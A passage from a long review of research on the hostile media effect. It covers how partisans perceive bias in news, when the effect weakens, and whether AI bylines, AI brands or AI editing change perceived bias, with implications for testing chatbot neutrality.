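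The Bayesian account explains why people judge a source differently, but it is less able to explain why they disagree about what a text contains. Some evidence also suggests that prior beliefs are only part of the explanation. *Hostile media perception affects news bias, but not news sharing intentions* (Lo Iacono and Dores Cruz, 2022) reports two preregistered experiments with American partisans, one on police conduct (817 people) and one on COVID-19 norms (819 people). Participants saw neutral coverage as biased when it came from an outlet on the other side of politics, and this effect remained after the researchers adjusted for what participants already believed about the outlet and the content of the news. If readers had only been applying those beliefs, the adjustment should have removed the effect. However, the adjustment may have been incomplete, because survey questions measure beliefs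 imperfectly. The adjustment in the Beirut experiment has the same weakness.

A reader can also reason correctly from a mistaken starting point. An appendix to *Misspecified Model Estimation and Its Impact on Predictions* (2023) models someone who underestimates the bias in his own views and in the outlets he knows well. He may think Fox News is neutral and CNN is far to the left. These mistakes distort his estimates of unfamiliar outlets, so he sees hostility in them too. On the −5 to +5 scale, a reader who mistakes a familiar outlet at +2 for the midpoint will place a balanced, unfamiliar outlet at −2.

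### Accusations and conversation

Readers get some of their beliefs about the media from politicians. In January 1988, 12% of Americans in a random sample said that coverage of the presidential election had a liberal bias. By November 1996, the figure was 43%. Watts and colleagues (1999) found that changes in how favorably the press covered the candidates did not explain the rise. They attributed it to increasing news coverage of conservative leaders' accusations of liberal bias. The explanation is plausible, but the study covered only three elections, and much else changed in American politics and media over those eight years.

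People may also get their idea of balance from friends and family. Eveland and Shah (2003), in *The Impact of Individual and Interpersonal Factors on Perceived News Media Bias*, argue that anyone who judges a report as biased must be comparing it with some idea of unbiased coverage. In *Think Political News Is Biased?* (2003), an Ohio State University press release about the research, Eveland said that "our conversational contacts influence our baseline." People mostly talk about politics with those who agree with them, so the opinions they hear start to seem like the normal range, and news that reflects the wider range seems slanted. This is a version of different standards in which the standard comes from a person's social circle rather than from years of weighing evidence selectively.

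Eveland and Shah tested the idea with a June 2000 national survey, using answers from 1,131 people who had described themselves as liberal or conservative. Participants rated their agreement that "most news media are biased against my views" from 1 to 6. The total amount of political discussion made no difference to how much bias people perceived. People who talked more with like-minded others perceived more bias, even after the researchers accounted for party, political involvement and overall discussion. Those who talked more with people on the other side perceived slightly less bias, but this result was not statistically significant.

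Talking with like-minded people was strongly related to perceiving media bias among Republicans, but almost unrelated among Democrats. Eveland and Shah had predicted this kind of difference, reasoning that Republicans could pass on conservative leaders' complaints about the press when they talked with each other.

Across both parties, though, the link was modest. An increase of one standard deviation in like-minded talk went with a rise of about a fifth of a point on the six-point scale. Eveland and Shah also acknowledge that their survey can't rule out reverse causation, in which people who feel attacked by the media seek out sympathetic company. Because they asked about "most news media," their result concerns general beliefs about the press, which may not fully carry over to how someone reads a particular article.

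Such beliefs could affect ratings of an article in two ways. A reader who expects bias might rate the article as biased without reading it carefully, or she might read closely and interpret neutral sentences as hostile. According to the handbook chapter, it is not clear which happens. In the second case, accusations and conversation would work through selective categorization, so the social and psychological explanations could both be correct.

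### What a hostile rating can mean

Suppose four supporters of the gun law each rate the balanced report at −1.5. The first has misread two neutral sentences as attacks on the law, and she might withdraw her complaint if somebody went through the report with her. A tester who discounts her rating is correcting a mistake about the text.

The second supporter describes every sentence correctly, so rereading won't change her mind. She thinks a fair report would sit at +1.5 because it would give the stronger case more room. Her *h* of 1.5 measures the distance between her definition of fairness and the tester's, and if the tester subtracts it, he replaces her definition with his own. Whether a fair report should give each side an equal hearing or follow the weight of the evidence is a question of values, but she may be right about the factual question of which way the evidence points. If most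 of the good research supports the law, a report that presents the research as evenly divided is misleading.

The third reader reasons as Gentzkow and Shapiro describe. She is confident about the effects of the law and infers that a source calling the evidence mixed is probably slanted. Her rating could change if she saw new research on gun laws or learned that the source had a good record for accuracy, but not if she reread the article. The fourth reader has heard for months that the press is against her side, so her rating may shift after a politician's speech even though the article stays the same.

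All four readers contribute the same number to a survey's average. The best available tests suggest the first kind of reader is common but don't rule out the others, so a tester has no good reason to treat all of *h* as error.

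## When does the effect weaken, vanish or reverse?

Readers can see much less hostile bias in the same text when they don't think it is news. Gunther and Schmitt (2004), in *Mapping Boundaries of the Hostile Media Effect*, gave people on opposite sides of the dispute over genetically modified food identical information, presented as either a news story or a student essay. Those who thought it was a news story saw it as biased against their own side, but this perception disappeared among those who thought it was a student essay.

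The perceptual shift, *h*, therefore depends partly on the conditions under which people read. In an approval-based neutrality test, the tester chooses many of these conditions, including who the raters are, what they learn about the text's author and audience, and whether they see other people's opinions of it. A tester who knew which conditions remove the shift could try to create them.

### How large an audience the text seems to have

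According to the UW-Madison news article *Hostile media or fair and balanced reporting?*, the two sides in Gunther and Schmitt's experiment were biotechnology researchers and members of a food cooperative that opposed genetically modified food. Neutral readers called the news version fair and balanced, which gives some independent support for treating it as such.

Krismer calculated the gap between the two sides' ratings as *g* = 0.81 for the news story and 0.12 for the essay. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen opponent of genetically modified food would, about 72% of the time, rate the news story as friendlier to the industry than a randomly chosen supporter would. For the essay, the figure is about 53%, close to the 50% expected if the two sides' ratings didn't differ.

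There is less evidence that the effect reversed. Gunther said that on some measures, partisans saw the essay as favoring their own view, but on the rating Krismer used, the gap was still very slightly in the hostile direction.

Gunther and Schmitt attribute the difference between the formats to how many people readers think each one reaches. Davison described a related phenomenon in 1983, the third-person effect, in which people tend to think that the media influence others more than themselves. This would give partisans a reason to read a newspaper story more warily than a student's essay. Gunther and Schmitt also compared how readers judged the text's influence on themselves and on a broader audience, and the results supported their explanation.

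Perceived reach also matters when journalists treat equal complaints as proof of balance. When Ron Seely of the *Wisconsin State Journal* wrote about proposed rules on mercury emissions, environmental groups and people with a stake in the utilities both told him that he had neglected their side. "I feel I've done my job if both sides complain," he said. But if partisans tend to see hostility in anything with a large readership, a newspaper reporter can expect some complaints from both sides even about a slanted story. Gunther advised journalists not to overreact to complaints, though he added that news can certainly be biased.

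A newspaper story and a student essay also differ in who wrote them. Readers might distrust a journalist's motives but not a student's, whatever the size of the audience. Gunther and Liebhart (2006) therefore varied the author and the audience separately, again with genetically modified food as the subject, and found that both mattered.

Krismer's meta-analysis includes only three studies with a text that seemed to have a small audience. The third is a 2012 dissertation by Brubaker on hostile media perception online. The table shows the gap between the two sides in each study, measured as Hedges' *g*, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

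| Study | Coded as wide reach | Coded as narrow reach |
|---|---|---|
| Gunther and Schmitt | 0.81 (0.48 to 1.15) | 0.12 (−0.20 to 0.45) |
| Gunther and Liebhart, one comparison | 0.50 (0.17 to 0.83) | 0.02 (−0.30 to 0.34) |
| Gunther and Liebhart, other comparison | 0.55 (0.22 to 0.88) | −0.16 (−0.48 to 0.16) |
| Brubaker | 0.52 (0.27 to 0.78) | 0.55 (0.30 to 0.81) and 0.50 (0.25 to 0.76) |

Krismer is probably mistaken in treating both of Gunther and Liebhart's comparisons as tests of reach. One compares groups of 160 and 154 readers, and the other compares groups of 164 and 150. Both pairs add up to 314, which suggests that Krismer divided the same readers twice, once by audience and once by author. If so, one of the "narrow reach" results is about authorship, and Krismer's analysis counts the same people twice. The only negative gap in the table, −0.16, would be a reversal of the effect,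 but its confidence interval includes zero.

Brubaker's results don't fit the pattern. The two sides disagreed by about the same amount in all three conditions. This may be because people think anything online can spread, so a small intended audience does little to reassure them.

Across the whole meta-analysis, the average gap was 0.71 for the 41 results with wide reach and 0.20 for the five with narrow reach. A single model of all the results estimated the difference at 0.41, with a confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.72. Krismer reports no significant difference, because the *p*-value was .07 after correcting for the number of tests in the thesis. The result would have been significant without that correction, since the interval excludes zero. With so few results for narrow reach, the lack of significance is weak evidence against the idea.

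Gunther, Miller and Liebhart (2009) tested whether the effect grows steadily with audience size. They recruited 152 people who were Native American or sympathetic to Native issues and had them read about genetically modified wild rice, a controversial subject for Native people in the upper Midwest. The text appeared to have a low, medium or high circulation, and its source was either friendly or not.

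As the apparent circulation rose, participants saw the information as steadily less favorable to their side. Overall, though, they tended toward assimilation, seeing it as closer to their own side than it was. All of the participants came from one side of the dispute, so the experiment can't show how far apart the judgments of two opposed groups would have been.

Hostile media perception probably weakens, and sometimes disappears, when the audience seems small. This is uncertain mainly because Gunther worked on all three supporting studies, which all concerned genetically modified crops or food. A tester using this finding would also have to decide which audience to describe. A chatbot's answer goes to one person, but the same system may give similar answers to millions of others, so the tester could truthfully describe the audience as small or large.

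### Whose name is on it

Readers also react to source cues when every version of a story seems to have a large audience. Arpan and Raney (2003) studied this with sports news, where people have strong loyalties but no policy is at stake. They varied which newspaper a story seemed to come from, and this affected how biased readers thought it was.

Lo Iacono and Dores Cruz ran a similar test with political news in June and July 2020. As part of the two experiments on police conduct and COVID-19 norms, they took short reports of real events that both CNN and Fox News had covered and randomly assigned each participant to see a report labeled as CNN's or Fox's. Participants rated how biased the report was from 0 to 4. They had given their political views two to three weeks earlier, on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative).

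One report described protests against social distancing orders, and which side saw more bias in it depended on whether the same text carried CNN's name or Fox's. With each step toward the conservative end of the scale, perceived bias rose by 0.14 points for the CNN version and fell by 0.09 points for the Fox version. Over the full scale, that works out to the most conservative readers rating the CNN version about 0.9 points more biased than the most liberal readers did, and the Fox version about 0.5 points less biased.

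When a report described a police officer killing a civilian, conservatives saw more bias than liberals did if it carried CNN's name, but the two groups' ratings barely differed if it carried Fox's. When the report was about an officer saving a civilian's life, the outlet made no significant difference. Lo Iacono and Dores Cruz conclude that a story must be controversial to set off hostile media perception. This is plausible, but the difference between the two police stories is small enough to be due to chance. The outlet effect was 0.15 points per step for the killing and 0.05 for the rescue, a difference of about 0.09 before rounding, with a standard error of about 0.06.

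These experiments are good evidence that an outlet's name affects how people judge its coverage, because participants were randomly assigned the name they saw. They are less informative about the direction of perceived bias, because participants rated whether the coverage was balanced, fair, accurate and so on, not which side it favored. A conservative who called the CNN version biased probably thought it leaned left, but the scale doesn't record that. For the same reason, the results can't be converted into the gap that Krismer's meta-analysis measures.

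Participants' ratings of bias also had little connection to what they said they would do with the news. The outlet's name made no significant difference to their willingness to share a story on social media, except for a marginal result with one of the four stories. People can apparently think a report is biased and still share it, so ratings of bias may be a poor guide to how people will use a text.

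*Does Tribe Trump Facts?* (Kaufhold, 2024) seems to contradict the finding about names, since partisans in the experiment thought the other side's content was hostile but not the outlets. The two results may be compatible, because Kaufhold's content was itself partisan and readers could judge it without relying on the outlet's name. A name may have more influence when a report gives readers few other clues about its leanings, as with the short, neutral reports that Lo Iacono and Dores Cruz used. Kaufhold also found that people who watched broadcast news were more moderate and saw less hostility than people who watched partisan cable channels. This doesn't show that broadcast news made them more tolerant, because moderate people may prefer it.

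Group identity is one explanation for why names matter, and Reid (2012) tested it in three experiments. As Lee (2023) explains the reasoning in *The contextual role of diversity in partisan communication*, people who are reminded of their party tend to see others, including the media, as members of their own group or the opposing one. They then exaggerate the differences between the groups, so they see news that supports the other group's view as hostile.

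If this is right, a survey could accidentally increase the effect by asking raters which party they support just before they read a text, because the question would remind them of their party identity. Lo Iacono and Dores Cruz avoided this by asking about politics weeks earlier. A tester can do the same, and can also leave out the source's name, though readers may still guess it from the style or content.

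### How involved the reader is

Researchers often say that hostile media perception occurs in people who are highly involved in an issue, but people can be involved in several ways. A delivery driver on strike may be involved through her values, pay, emotions and union, while someone who cares about animal experiments may be involved only through her values and emotions.

Studies that separate these kinds of involvement have linked only some of them to hostile perceptions. Choi, Yang and Chang (2009) found that South Korean students with value-related involvement saw more hostility, but that expecting personal consequences from an issue made no difference. This may be consistent with the findings from the UPS strike, because the employees had a great deal at stake but also belonged to the organizations in dispute. Christen and colleagues considered that membership more important than strength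 of opinion.

The wild rice experiment offers some support for that view. Participants who identified more strongly with the group judged the information less favorably, while those with more extreme attitudes judged it more favorably. Partisans recruited through an advocacy organization could therefore give different ratings from partisans selected by how strongly they answer an opinion question. Studies that select people by their opinions will include many who hold extreme opinions but don't feel that they belong to a side.

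Emotion may matter more than a person's judgment that an issue is important. Matthes (2013), in *The Affective Underpinning of Hostile Media Perceptions*, notes that researchers had usually measured involvement as personal importance, although Vallone, Ross and Lepper had raised the question of emotion in 1985. In three surveys, Matthes measured emotional involvement as general arousal or specific emotions, and found that it helped explain hostile perceptions even after he controlled for personal importance.

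The surveys don't establish whether anger or the perception of hostility came first, because news that seems hostile can make people angry. In the Beirut experiment, students' perceptions of bias were linked more closely to how much they thought they knew about the conflict than to how emotional they felt about it. Knowing about an issue is different from thinking it important, so the two findings don't directly conflict, but together they make it hard to name one kind of involvement as the cause.

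The two meta-analyses differ on whether involvement matters. Hansen and Kim found that the effect was larger when people were more involved (regression coefficient .176, *p* = .045), although it also appeared when involvement was relatively low. Krismer found no significant difference by involvement, and the average gap was slightly larger in the less involved group (0.81) than in the more involved group (0.62). Hansen and Kim also found no significant difference between newspapers and other media, or between experiments and surveys.

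Much of the disagreement between Krismer's thesis and Hansen and Kim comes from how they sorted the studies. Hansen and Kim judged involvement by where participants came from, counting members of interest groups as highly involved, randomly selected people as less involved, and everyone else as in between. Krismer objects that a random sample may contain many people who care deeply about a well-known political issue. Krismer also criticizes Hansen and Kim for using coding that other researchers would find hard to repeat, and for ignoring the questions about opinion strength that participants in most studies answered before the experiment.

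Krismer used those questions instead. A study's participants counted as highly involved if the researchers had measured their positions on a scale from one side to the other and removed those near the middle. All other studies went into the low-involvement group. This rule is easier to apply, but it is poor at identifying people who care about an issue. The UPS managers and striking Teamsters counted as having low involvement because researchers had sorted them by employer and union instead of with an opinion scale.

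The choice affects the result because the UPS study produced two of the largest gaps in the low group, 1.31 and 1.46. A study of partisans in the Bosnian conflict produced another large gap, 1.49. In a rough calculation from Krismer's figures, unweighted for sample size, the gaps average 0.45 in the high group and 0.73 in the low group. Moving these three results into the high group changes the averages to 0.53 in the high group and 0.50 in the low group.

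All five results for texts with narrow reach are also in Krismer's high group. Leaving them out as well raises that group's average to 0.58. The more involved group then has the slightly larger gap, but the difference is too small to confirm Hansen and Kim's finding and could easily change with different decisions about other studies.

The meta-analyses also look further apart than they are because they used different statistical thresholds. Hansen and Kim tested three possible influences on the size of the effect, and only involvement was significant. If they had applied Krismer's correction to their three tests, the *p*-value for involvement would have been about .14. Even apart from the problems with their regression, their result is suggestive at best.

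The studies in both meta-analyses also vary little in how involved their participants are. Researchers usually recruit people who have already taken a side, because people must have a side to see bias against it. Comparing two committed groups may therefore show no difference even if the effect requires commitment. Studies of people with only a mild preference provide better evidence. For example, neither the students who favored one side in the UPS strike nor the Carter and Reagan supporters who rated the same articles for Vallone and colleagues clearly showed hostile media perception. This suggests that a mild preference is often not enough to produce the effect, but it doesn't show that the effect grows stronger with each increase in involvement.

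This makes it hard to choose raters. People with mild opinions would probably rate the text's slant more accurately, but their ratings may not show whether committed opponents can accept the same answer, which is a central reason for the test.

### How familiar the outlet is

Peterson and Kagalwala (2021), in *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt*, matched people's survey answers with records of the websites they had visited. They found that partisans had hostile views of outlets associated with the other party but rarely encountered their stories. They argue that people judge these outlets by negative and inaccurate stereotypes.

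Peterson and Kagalwala ran three survey experiments in which people read stories from an outlet associated with the other party. Reading nonpolitical stories or neutral political ones made participants less hostile toward the outlet. Such stories are widely available on partisan news sites, and the researchers note that the online content of major partisan outlets differs less than people imagine.

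These results fit the idea that readers can reason sensibly from mistaken beliefs. Suppose a conservative assumes that everything an unfamiliar liberal site publishes is propaganda. If she reads a plain weather report and a fair account of a Senate vote there, she has good reason to revise her opinion. Reading openly slanted stories might not change her mind, because they would confirm what she already suspected.

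The experiments show a change in how people view outlets, which is not quite the same as seeing less bias in a particular article. A reader who has come to trust a site more might still object to its next article on gun control. It is also uncertain how long an improvement after a few stories would last in everyday life, where people mostly avoid the other side's outlets. Lo Iacono and Dores Cruz suggest a field experiment that would follow people over time to see whether repeated contact with neutral coverage has effects that outlast the experiment.

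For AI systems, these findings raise the question of when to collect ratings. Someone who has used a chatbot for months to plan meals and fix spreadsheets may rate its political answers differently from someone who knows it only by reputation. The average rating could therefore change from one year to the next because raters have become more familiar with the system, even if its answers have stayed the same.

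### What other readers think

Most experiments on hostile media perception ask each person for a private judgment. On social media, people often see a post together with other readers' reactions, and Lee tested whether these reactions change how biased the post seems. The experiment took place in July 2023, about a year after the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that had made abortion a constitutional right. The 574 participants were Democrats (64%) and Republicans.

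Each participant spent at least a minute viewing an invented Facebook post that either condemned or celebrated the Court's decision. Every post had four comments and 110 emoji reactions. In one version, three of the comments and 101 of the emojis supported the post. In another, the comments and emojis were evenly divided, and in the third, most of them opposed the post.

Participants ordinarily saw a post from the other side as more biased than one from their own, but this gap was smaller when most reactions opposed the post. Seeing less hostile bias was associated with less discomfort toward supporters of the other party and less intention to take part in politics. *The role of opinion diversity in the hostile media effect* (2026), a journal article with the same sample size, has since presented this research.

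"Diversity" is a slightly misleading name for the condition that reduced the gap, because most of the comments in it disagreed with the post. A supporter of abortion rights who read an anti-abortion post in that condition mostly saw comments from people who agreed with her. Opinions were most mixed in the version with evenly divided comments. Lee's result therefore doesn't show that people become fairer judges after seeing a mixture of views.

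Lee's explanation is that people treat others' reactions as evidence about a post's bias, or as a sign of how they are expected to respond. Perceived reach could also explain the result, since a reader who sees a crowd rejecting an anti-abortion post may worry less that it will persuade anyone, and so have less reason to look for danger in it. Some participants may also have rated the whole page, including the comments, instead of just the post. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

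Lee used openly partisan posts, so the experiment concerns the relative form of hostile media perception. It does not show whether other people's comments would stop readers on opposing sides from accusing a balanced text of opposite biases. The mere presence of people from the other side does not seem to be enough, since most of the students in the Beirut experiment watched the news in a room with people who disagreed with them, and their ratings were still very far apart.

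If raters can see one another's scores or comments, the two sides may move closer together because they are influencing each other. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence about the text, even if it looked like a better result. A tester who wants independent judgments should therefore hide other people's ratings until everyone has finished.

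## Do readers see less hostile bias when the author is an AI?

Naming an AI as the author might change how biased a report seems, since a newspaper's name can do so. Readers who think a journalist is biased can easily imagine why. She and her friends vote, and she may own a gun or have marched against guns. Such reasons are harder to imagine for a computer program.

The machine heuristic is a mental shortcut in which readers assume a text is objective simply because a machine produced it. Huh, Kubin and von Sikorski (2025), in *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?*, trace the idea to Sundar and Nass (2001), who found that people considered news more credible when they thought a machine had selected it than when they thought a journalist had.

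The earlier example of a careful reader and an unfamiliar source shows how much this assumption could matter. The supporter of the gun law, who gave odds of 80%, 15% and 5% that the evidence favored the law, was mixed or went against it, concluded that a source calling it mixed had an 80% chance of leaning against her. Now suppose she thinks the author is a machine, and that a machine has a 90% chance of being accurate and a 5% chance of leaning each way. Bayes' rule gives:

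P(leans against her | report of "mixed") = (0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.05) ≈ 0.23

She also believes the report much more when the machine is the author. Her confidence that the evidence favors the law stays at 80% after she reads the report from the unfamiliar source, but falls to 23% after she reads the machine's. If people think this way, an AI author should seem less hostile and be more persuasive.

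Perceived reach could work against this, because an automated system can write for millions.

### Experiments with AI bylines

Jia and Liu (2021), in *Algorithmic or Human Source?*, showed 511 Americans 15 headlines about Donald Trump in January 2021. Five were favorable to him, five were unfavorable and five were neutral, judging by the ratings of 90 people in a trial run. The byline named a staff reporter called Jim Richard, "an automated journalism algorithm," or both, and each participant saw only one of these versions. Participants rated the headlines on a scale from −5 (biased against Trump) to +5 (biased in his favor). The table shows how many points apart the average ratings of Trump's supporters and opponents were:

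| Headlines | Algorithm | Algorithm and reporter | Reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavorable to Trump | 1.07 | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| Neutral | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Favorable to Trump | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.18 |

In all nine cases, Trump's supporters thought the headlines were less friendly to him than his opponents did. The neutral headlines produced the absolute form of hostile media perception when the algorithm was the author, with opponents rating them +0.51 and supporters −0.37. The gaps were smallest under the reporter's name, the opposite of what the machine heuristic predicts, but the differences between bylines were small enough to be due to chance.

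Jia and Liu had also expected readers to see less hostile bias when the author was an algorithm, though for a different reason. Earlier research had found that people perceive more hostile bias in more credible sources, and participants did consider human authors more credible than algorithms (4.19 against 3.75 on a seven-point scale). One weakness of the experiment is that a language model wrote the headlines and nobody corrected the grammar. A staff reporter would be unlikely to write "Trump Said That Shouldn't Matter Those State of The Union Ratings". Participants still rated the reporter as much more humanlike than the algorithm, so they had at least noticed the byline.

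Unlike Jia and Liu, Huh and colleagues found that readers perceived less hostile bias when the author was an AI. They ran two preregistered experiments, with 408 Americans in September 2022 and 789 in November. Everyone read the same article on gun regulation, supposedly from *USA Today*, with three arguments on each side. The listed author was a journalist named Charlie Miller, an AI named JAMIE, or both. On a seven-point scale, hostile perception was lower with JAMIE alone than with the journalist alone, by 0.53 points in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. These effects are modest, roughly 0.4 and 0.3 standard deviations. Adding JAMIE's name to the journalist's made no significant difference overall.

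The AI byline had its largest effect on people with a negative view of AI, lowering their hostile perception by 0.80 and 0.71 points. It had no significant effect on people with a positive view. Huh and colleagues had predicted the opposite, and they suggest that skeptics were pleasantly surprised by a professional article. A simpler explanation may be that the attitude scores were read backwards. The paper describes the scale as running from 1 for "agree" to 7 for "disagree," with statements such as "Artificial intelligence will benefit humankind." A low score would mean a positive view, unless the researchers reversed the scores before their analysis. If they did not, the byline had its largest effect on people with a positive view of AI, as they had predicted.

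There are two other reasons to treat the size of the effect with caution. The researchers removed about a fifth of the participants for failing a check on the experimental setup. If people who overlook an AI's name differ from people who overlook a journalist's, removing them makes the remaining groups less comparable. Average hostile perception also fell from 3.61 in the first experiment to 2.64 in the second, which used the same article and questions but a somewhat different sample. That drop was larger than the change in ratings when an AI replaced the journalist.

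*Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* (2025) reports an experiment on political news by human and "news bot" journalists. Readers trusted the human journalists more and had more positive attitudes toward them, but saw the AI journalists as less biased. These views are compatible, since a reader may think that a program has no political agenda and still doubt that it understands the news.

In *Does Polarizing News Become Less Polarizing When Written by an AI?*, Wischnewski and Krämer tested whether a machine byline would weaken people's tendency to find news more credible when it confirms their views, and found no evidence that it did. Participants considered machine authors as competent as human ones but less trustworthy. They also felt less enthusiasm when they thought a machine had written the article, but no less anger. This counts against the idea that an AI byline calms readers down, because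 anger is more likely than enthusiasm to make a text seem hostile.

The experiments may disagree partly because they asked about different things. Jia and Liu's table of results reports the bias of the headlines. Huh and colleagues asked about the author, for example whether someone who opposes gun regulation had written the article. *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* also reports a result about the journalists. A reader can believe that JAMIE has no opinion about guns and still think that its article favors gun owners. An AI byline may therefore make the writer seem less biased without much changing ratings of the text, which most neutrality tests collect. But the experiments also differed in topic and format, and no single experiment shows which difference was responsible.

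### Whether AI still seems to have no side

Most participants in these early experiments had probably never knowingly read political news by an AI. Huh and colleagues ran their second experiment the month ChatGPT was released. By June 2026, about half of American adults used AI chatbots and roughly a quarter used them every day, according to the Pew Research Center (2026). The byline experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because a "news bot" a researcher has just described is very different from a product people use regularly.

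AI has also become a political subject. President Trump has attacked "woke" AI, and Elon Musk has complained of left-wing bias in its training data. Watts and colleagues linked accusations of bias to perceptions of bias in the news, but only by comparing trends over time. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested the effect of such accusations directly in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*.

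Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. In December 2025 and early January 2026, each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT about one of these beliefs. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making up evidence. Before the conversation, they randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions:

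- **No message.** Participants saw only a waiting screen.
- **General warning.** They read that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced, with no mention of a direction.
- **Light partisan warning.** They read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the other party's side and could produce "subtle biases" against their own.
- **Strong partisan warning.** They read the same text, plus facts linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to the other party, with a photograph of him beside one of its leaders.

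Without a message, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the light partisan warning and 0.86 after the strong one, so the warnings made ChatGPT 23% and 28% less persuasive. The confidence intervals are wide, at 9% to 35% and 16% to 40%. The share of people who completely abandoned the belief dropped from 34.4% with no message to 22.1% with the strong warning. The general warning that ChatGPT might be biased made almost no difference, so the effect came from telling people that it leaned against them.

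This fits the prediction that a source loses persuasive power when readers think it leans against them. But people who saw the strong warning also wrote more and argued more. DiGiuseppe and Robison take this as a sign that the warning made people want to defend their side, not just reassess how reliable the source is.

The two versions of the strong warning also show how easily a company can be made to look partisan in either direction. Republicans read about Altman's donations to Democrats, while Democrats read about his $1 million donation to Trump's inaugural fund. Both accounts were true. After talking to ChatGPT, participants in both parties who had read the warning were more likely to say that it was biased against their party than those who had seen no message, although everyone had talked to the same model under the same instructions.

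Even without a message, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Some of them may have been right, since other studies have found that chatbots' political answers tend to lean left. This difference between the parties is another reason to doubt that *h* is equal for both sides in a neutrality test. But as of last winter, most people who saw no message did not have strong opinions about ChatGPT's politics.

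People do not always reject what a chatbot tells them when they know it leans left or right. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 Americans use left-leaning and right-leaning chatbots to check political headlines. They built both from GPT-5.1 by giving it a political persona and limiting its searches to outlets on one side, such as MSNBC or Fox News. They named some of the outlets to participants and used colored labels to mark each source as left or right, but did not say that the chatbots themselves leaned.

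Both chatbots lowered trust in false headlines and raised it in true ones, even among participants with opposing politics. The chatbot's perceived politics mattered only for true headlines far from the participant's views, where a chatbot that also seemed politically distant raised trust less. Participants also followed the chatbots' wrong answers, so the changes in trust don't show that they were good at judging the answers.

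DiGiuseppe and Robison found a broader effect than He and colleagues, perhaps because their participants were defending their own beliefs against a model trying to change them. Checking a headline is less personal, and He and colleagues designed their chatbots to open with a verdict and cite at least three sources. Neither experiment measured whether people saw bias in a balanced text. Together they suggest that an AI's supposed politics matter most when people feel their own side is under attack, which is also when hostile media perception tends to occur.

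### Using AI to remove slant

An AI can also edit a text without readers knowing. Their opinions of AI then can't affect how biased they find the text, so researchers can test whether changing the words is enough to reduce perceived bias. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) had OpenAI's o3-mini edit ten opinion headlines and their subheadings from MSNBC, a liberal outlet. They chose the ten that conservatives in a trial run had trusted least.

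In the first experiment, the model only replaced emotional words with milder ones. In "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate," for example, "attack" became "criticism" and "license" became "permission." Among 176 Republicans who each saw only one version, this had no significant effect on how biased, trustworthy or complete the headlines seemed, or on how willing people were to consider the writer's view. A separate group of conservatives who saw both versions side by side rated the edited ones as slightly less biased (59.4 versus 63.1 out of 100).

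In the second experiment, the model could rephrase whole sentences. The same headline became "Trump's recent stance on the Civil Rights Act viewed as permitting discrimination." The 176 conservatives saw less bias in the rewritten headlines, by 0.34 points on a scale from 0 to 6, and trusted them more, by 0.37 points on a scale from 1 to 7. They also found the rewritten headlines slightly more complete. The 172 liberals trusted the new versions slightly more too, by 0.16 points. Across both groups, people became somewhat more willing to consider the writer's perspective.

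One side's ratings improved without a loss on the other, which is encouraging, but the rewritten headlines were not necessarily neutral. Feroz and Kunst asked the model to match "a conservative communication style," so they were partly testing whether conservatives prefer text written for them. The rewriting may also have changed the substance. Conservative raters who compared the two versions said in 38% of their judgments that the factual claims had changed, compared with 24% for the word swaps. A headline that reports an accusation makes a weaker claim than one that states it as fact, so a reader who finds it less biased may be right. The experiment therefore shows that editing can reduce actual slant, or at least shift it, but not that editing can stop partisans from seeing balanced texts as biased against them.

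The language models greatly overestimated how well this editing would work. Feroz and Kunst had o3-mini simulate each participant, based on their age, gender, race and attitudes, and rate the same headlines. In the first experiment, the simulated Republicans saw 0.44 points less bias after the word swaps, while the real ones showed no clear change. Five other models, including GPT-5, also wrongly predicted that the swaps would work. In the second experiment, simulated conservatives reported a drop in bias of 0.96 points, almost three times the real figure, and an improvement in completeness of 0.50 points instead of 0.15.

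The models also mispredicted who would respond. All six predicted a stronger effect among people who identified more with their political group, but the human participants showed no such pattern. Three also wrongly predicted that liberals would react badly. A developer who replaced human raters with simulated ones could think that a cosmetic edit had solved the problem, or reject a useful change because of a predicted backlash that would never happen.

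### The word "AI" and the names of products

People now usually encounter AI under a brand name, and some brands have political reputations. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the clearest case. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) examined about 1.7 million fact-check requests that users of the social network X made to Grok and another chatbot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. Users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity.

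Renault and colleagues also ran a preregistered experiment in which 1,592 Americans read fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional ones do in other studies. Democrats and Republicans responded differently when they knew a fact-check came from Grok. Naming Perplexity did not divide them, even though its users on X leaned Democratic. The experiment measured beliefs, not perceived slant, so it is indirect evidence about neutrality ratings. It suggests that a brand name divides readers when they associate it with a political side.

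That association can be a poor guide to the answers. In *AI's Political Architecture*, one of Westwood's coauthors writes that Americans judged Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025. In 2026, Stray and colleagues found that Grok was the only model whose default answers did not, on average, get more approval from liberals than from conservatives. The studies used different questions, so comparing them can't show exactly how Grok changed. Still, a rater who sees the name may be judging Musk, or an older version of the model, as much as the answer.

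The word "AI" alone probably has a weaker and less predictable effect. The best evidence that it reduces hostile perception comes from 2022, and other experiments from that time found no benefit. The label may still reassure some readers, since many people have no strong view of ChatGPT's politics. But opinions of AI itself have begun to differ by party. In a May 2026 poll reported by Axios (2026), 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats.

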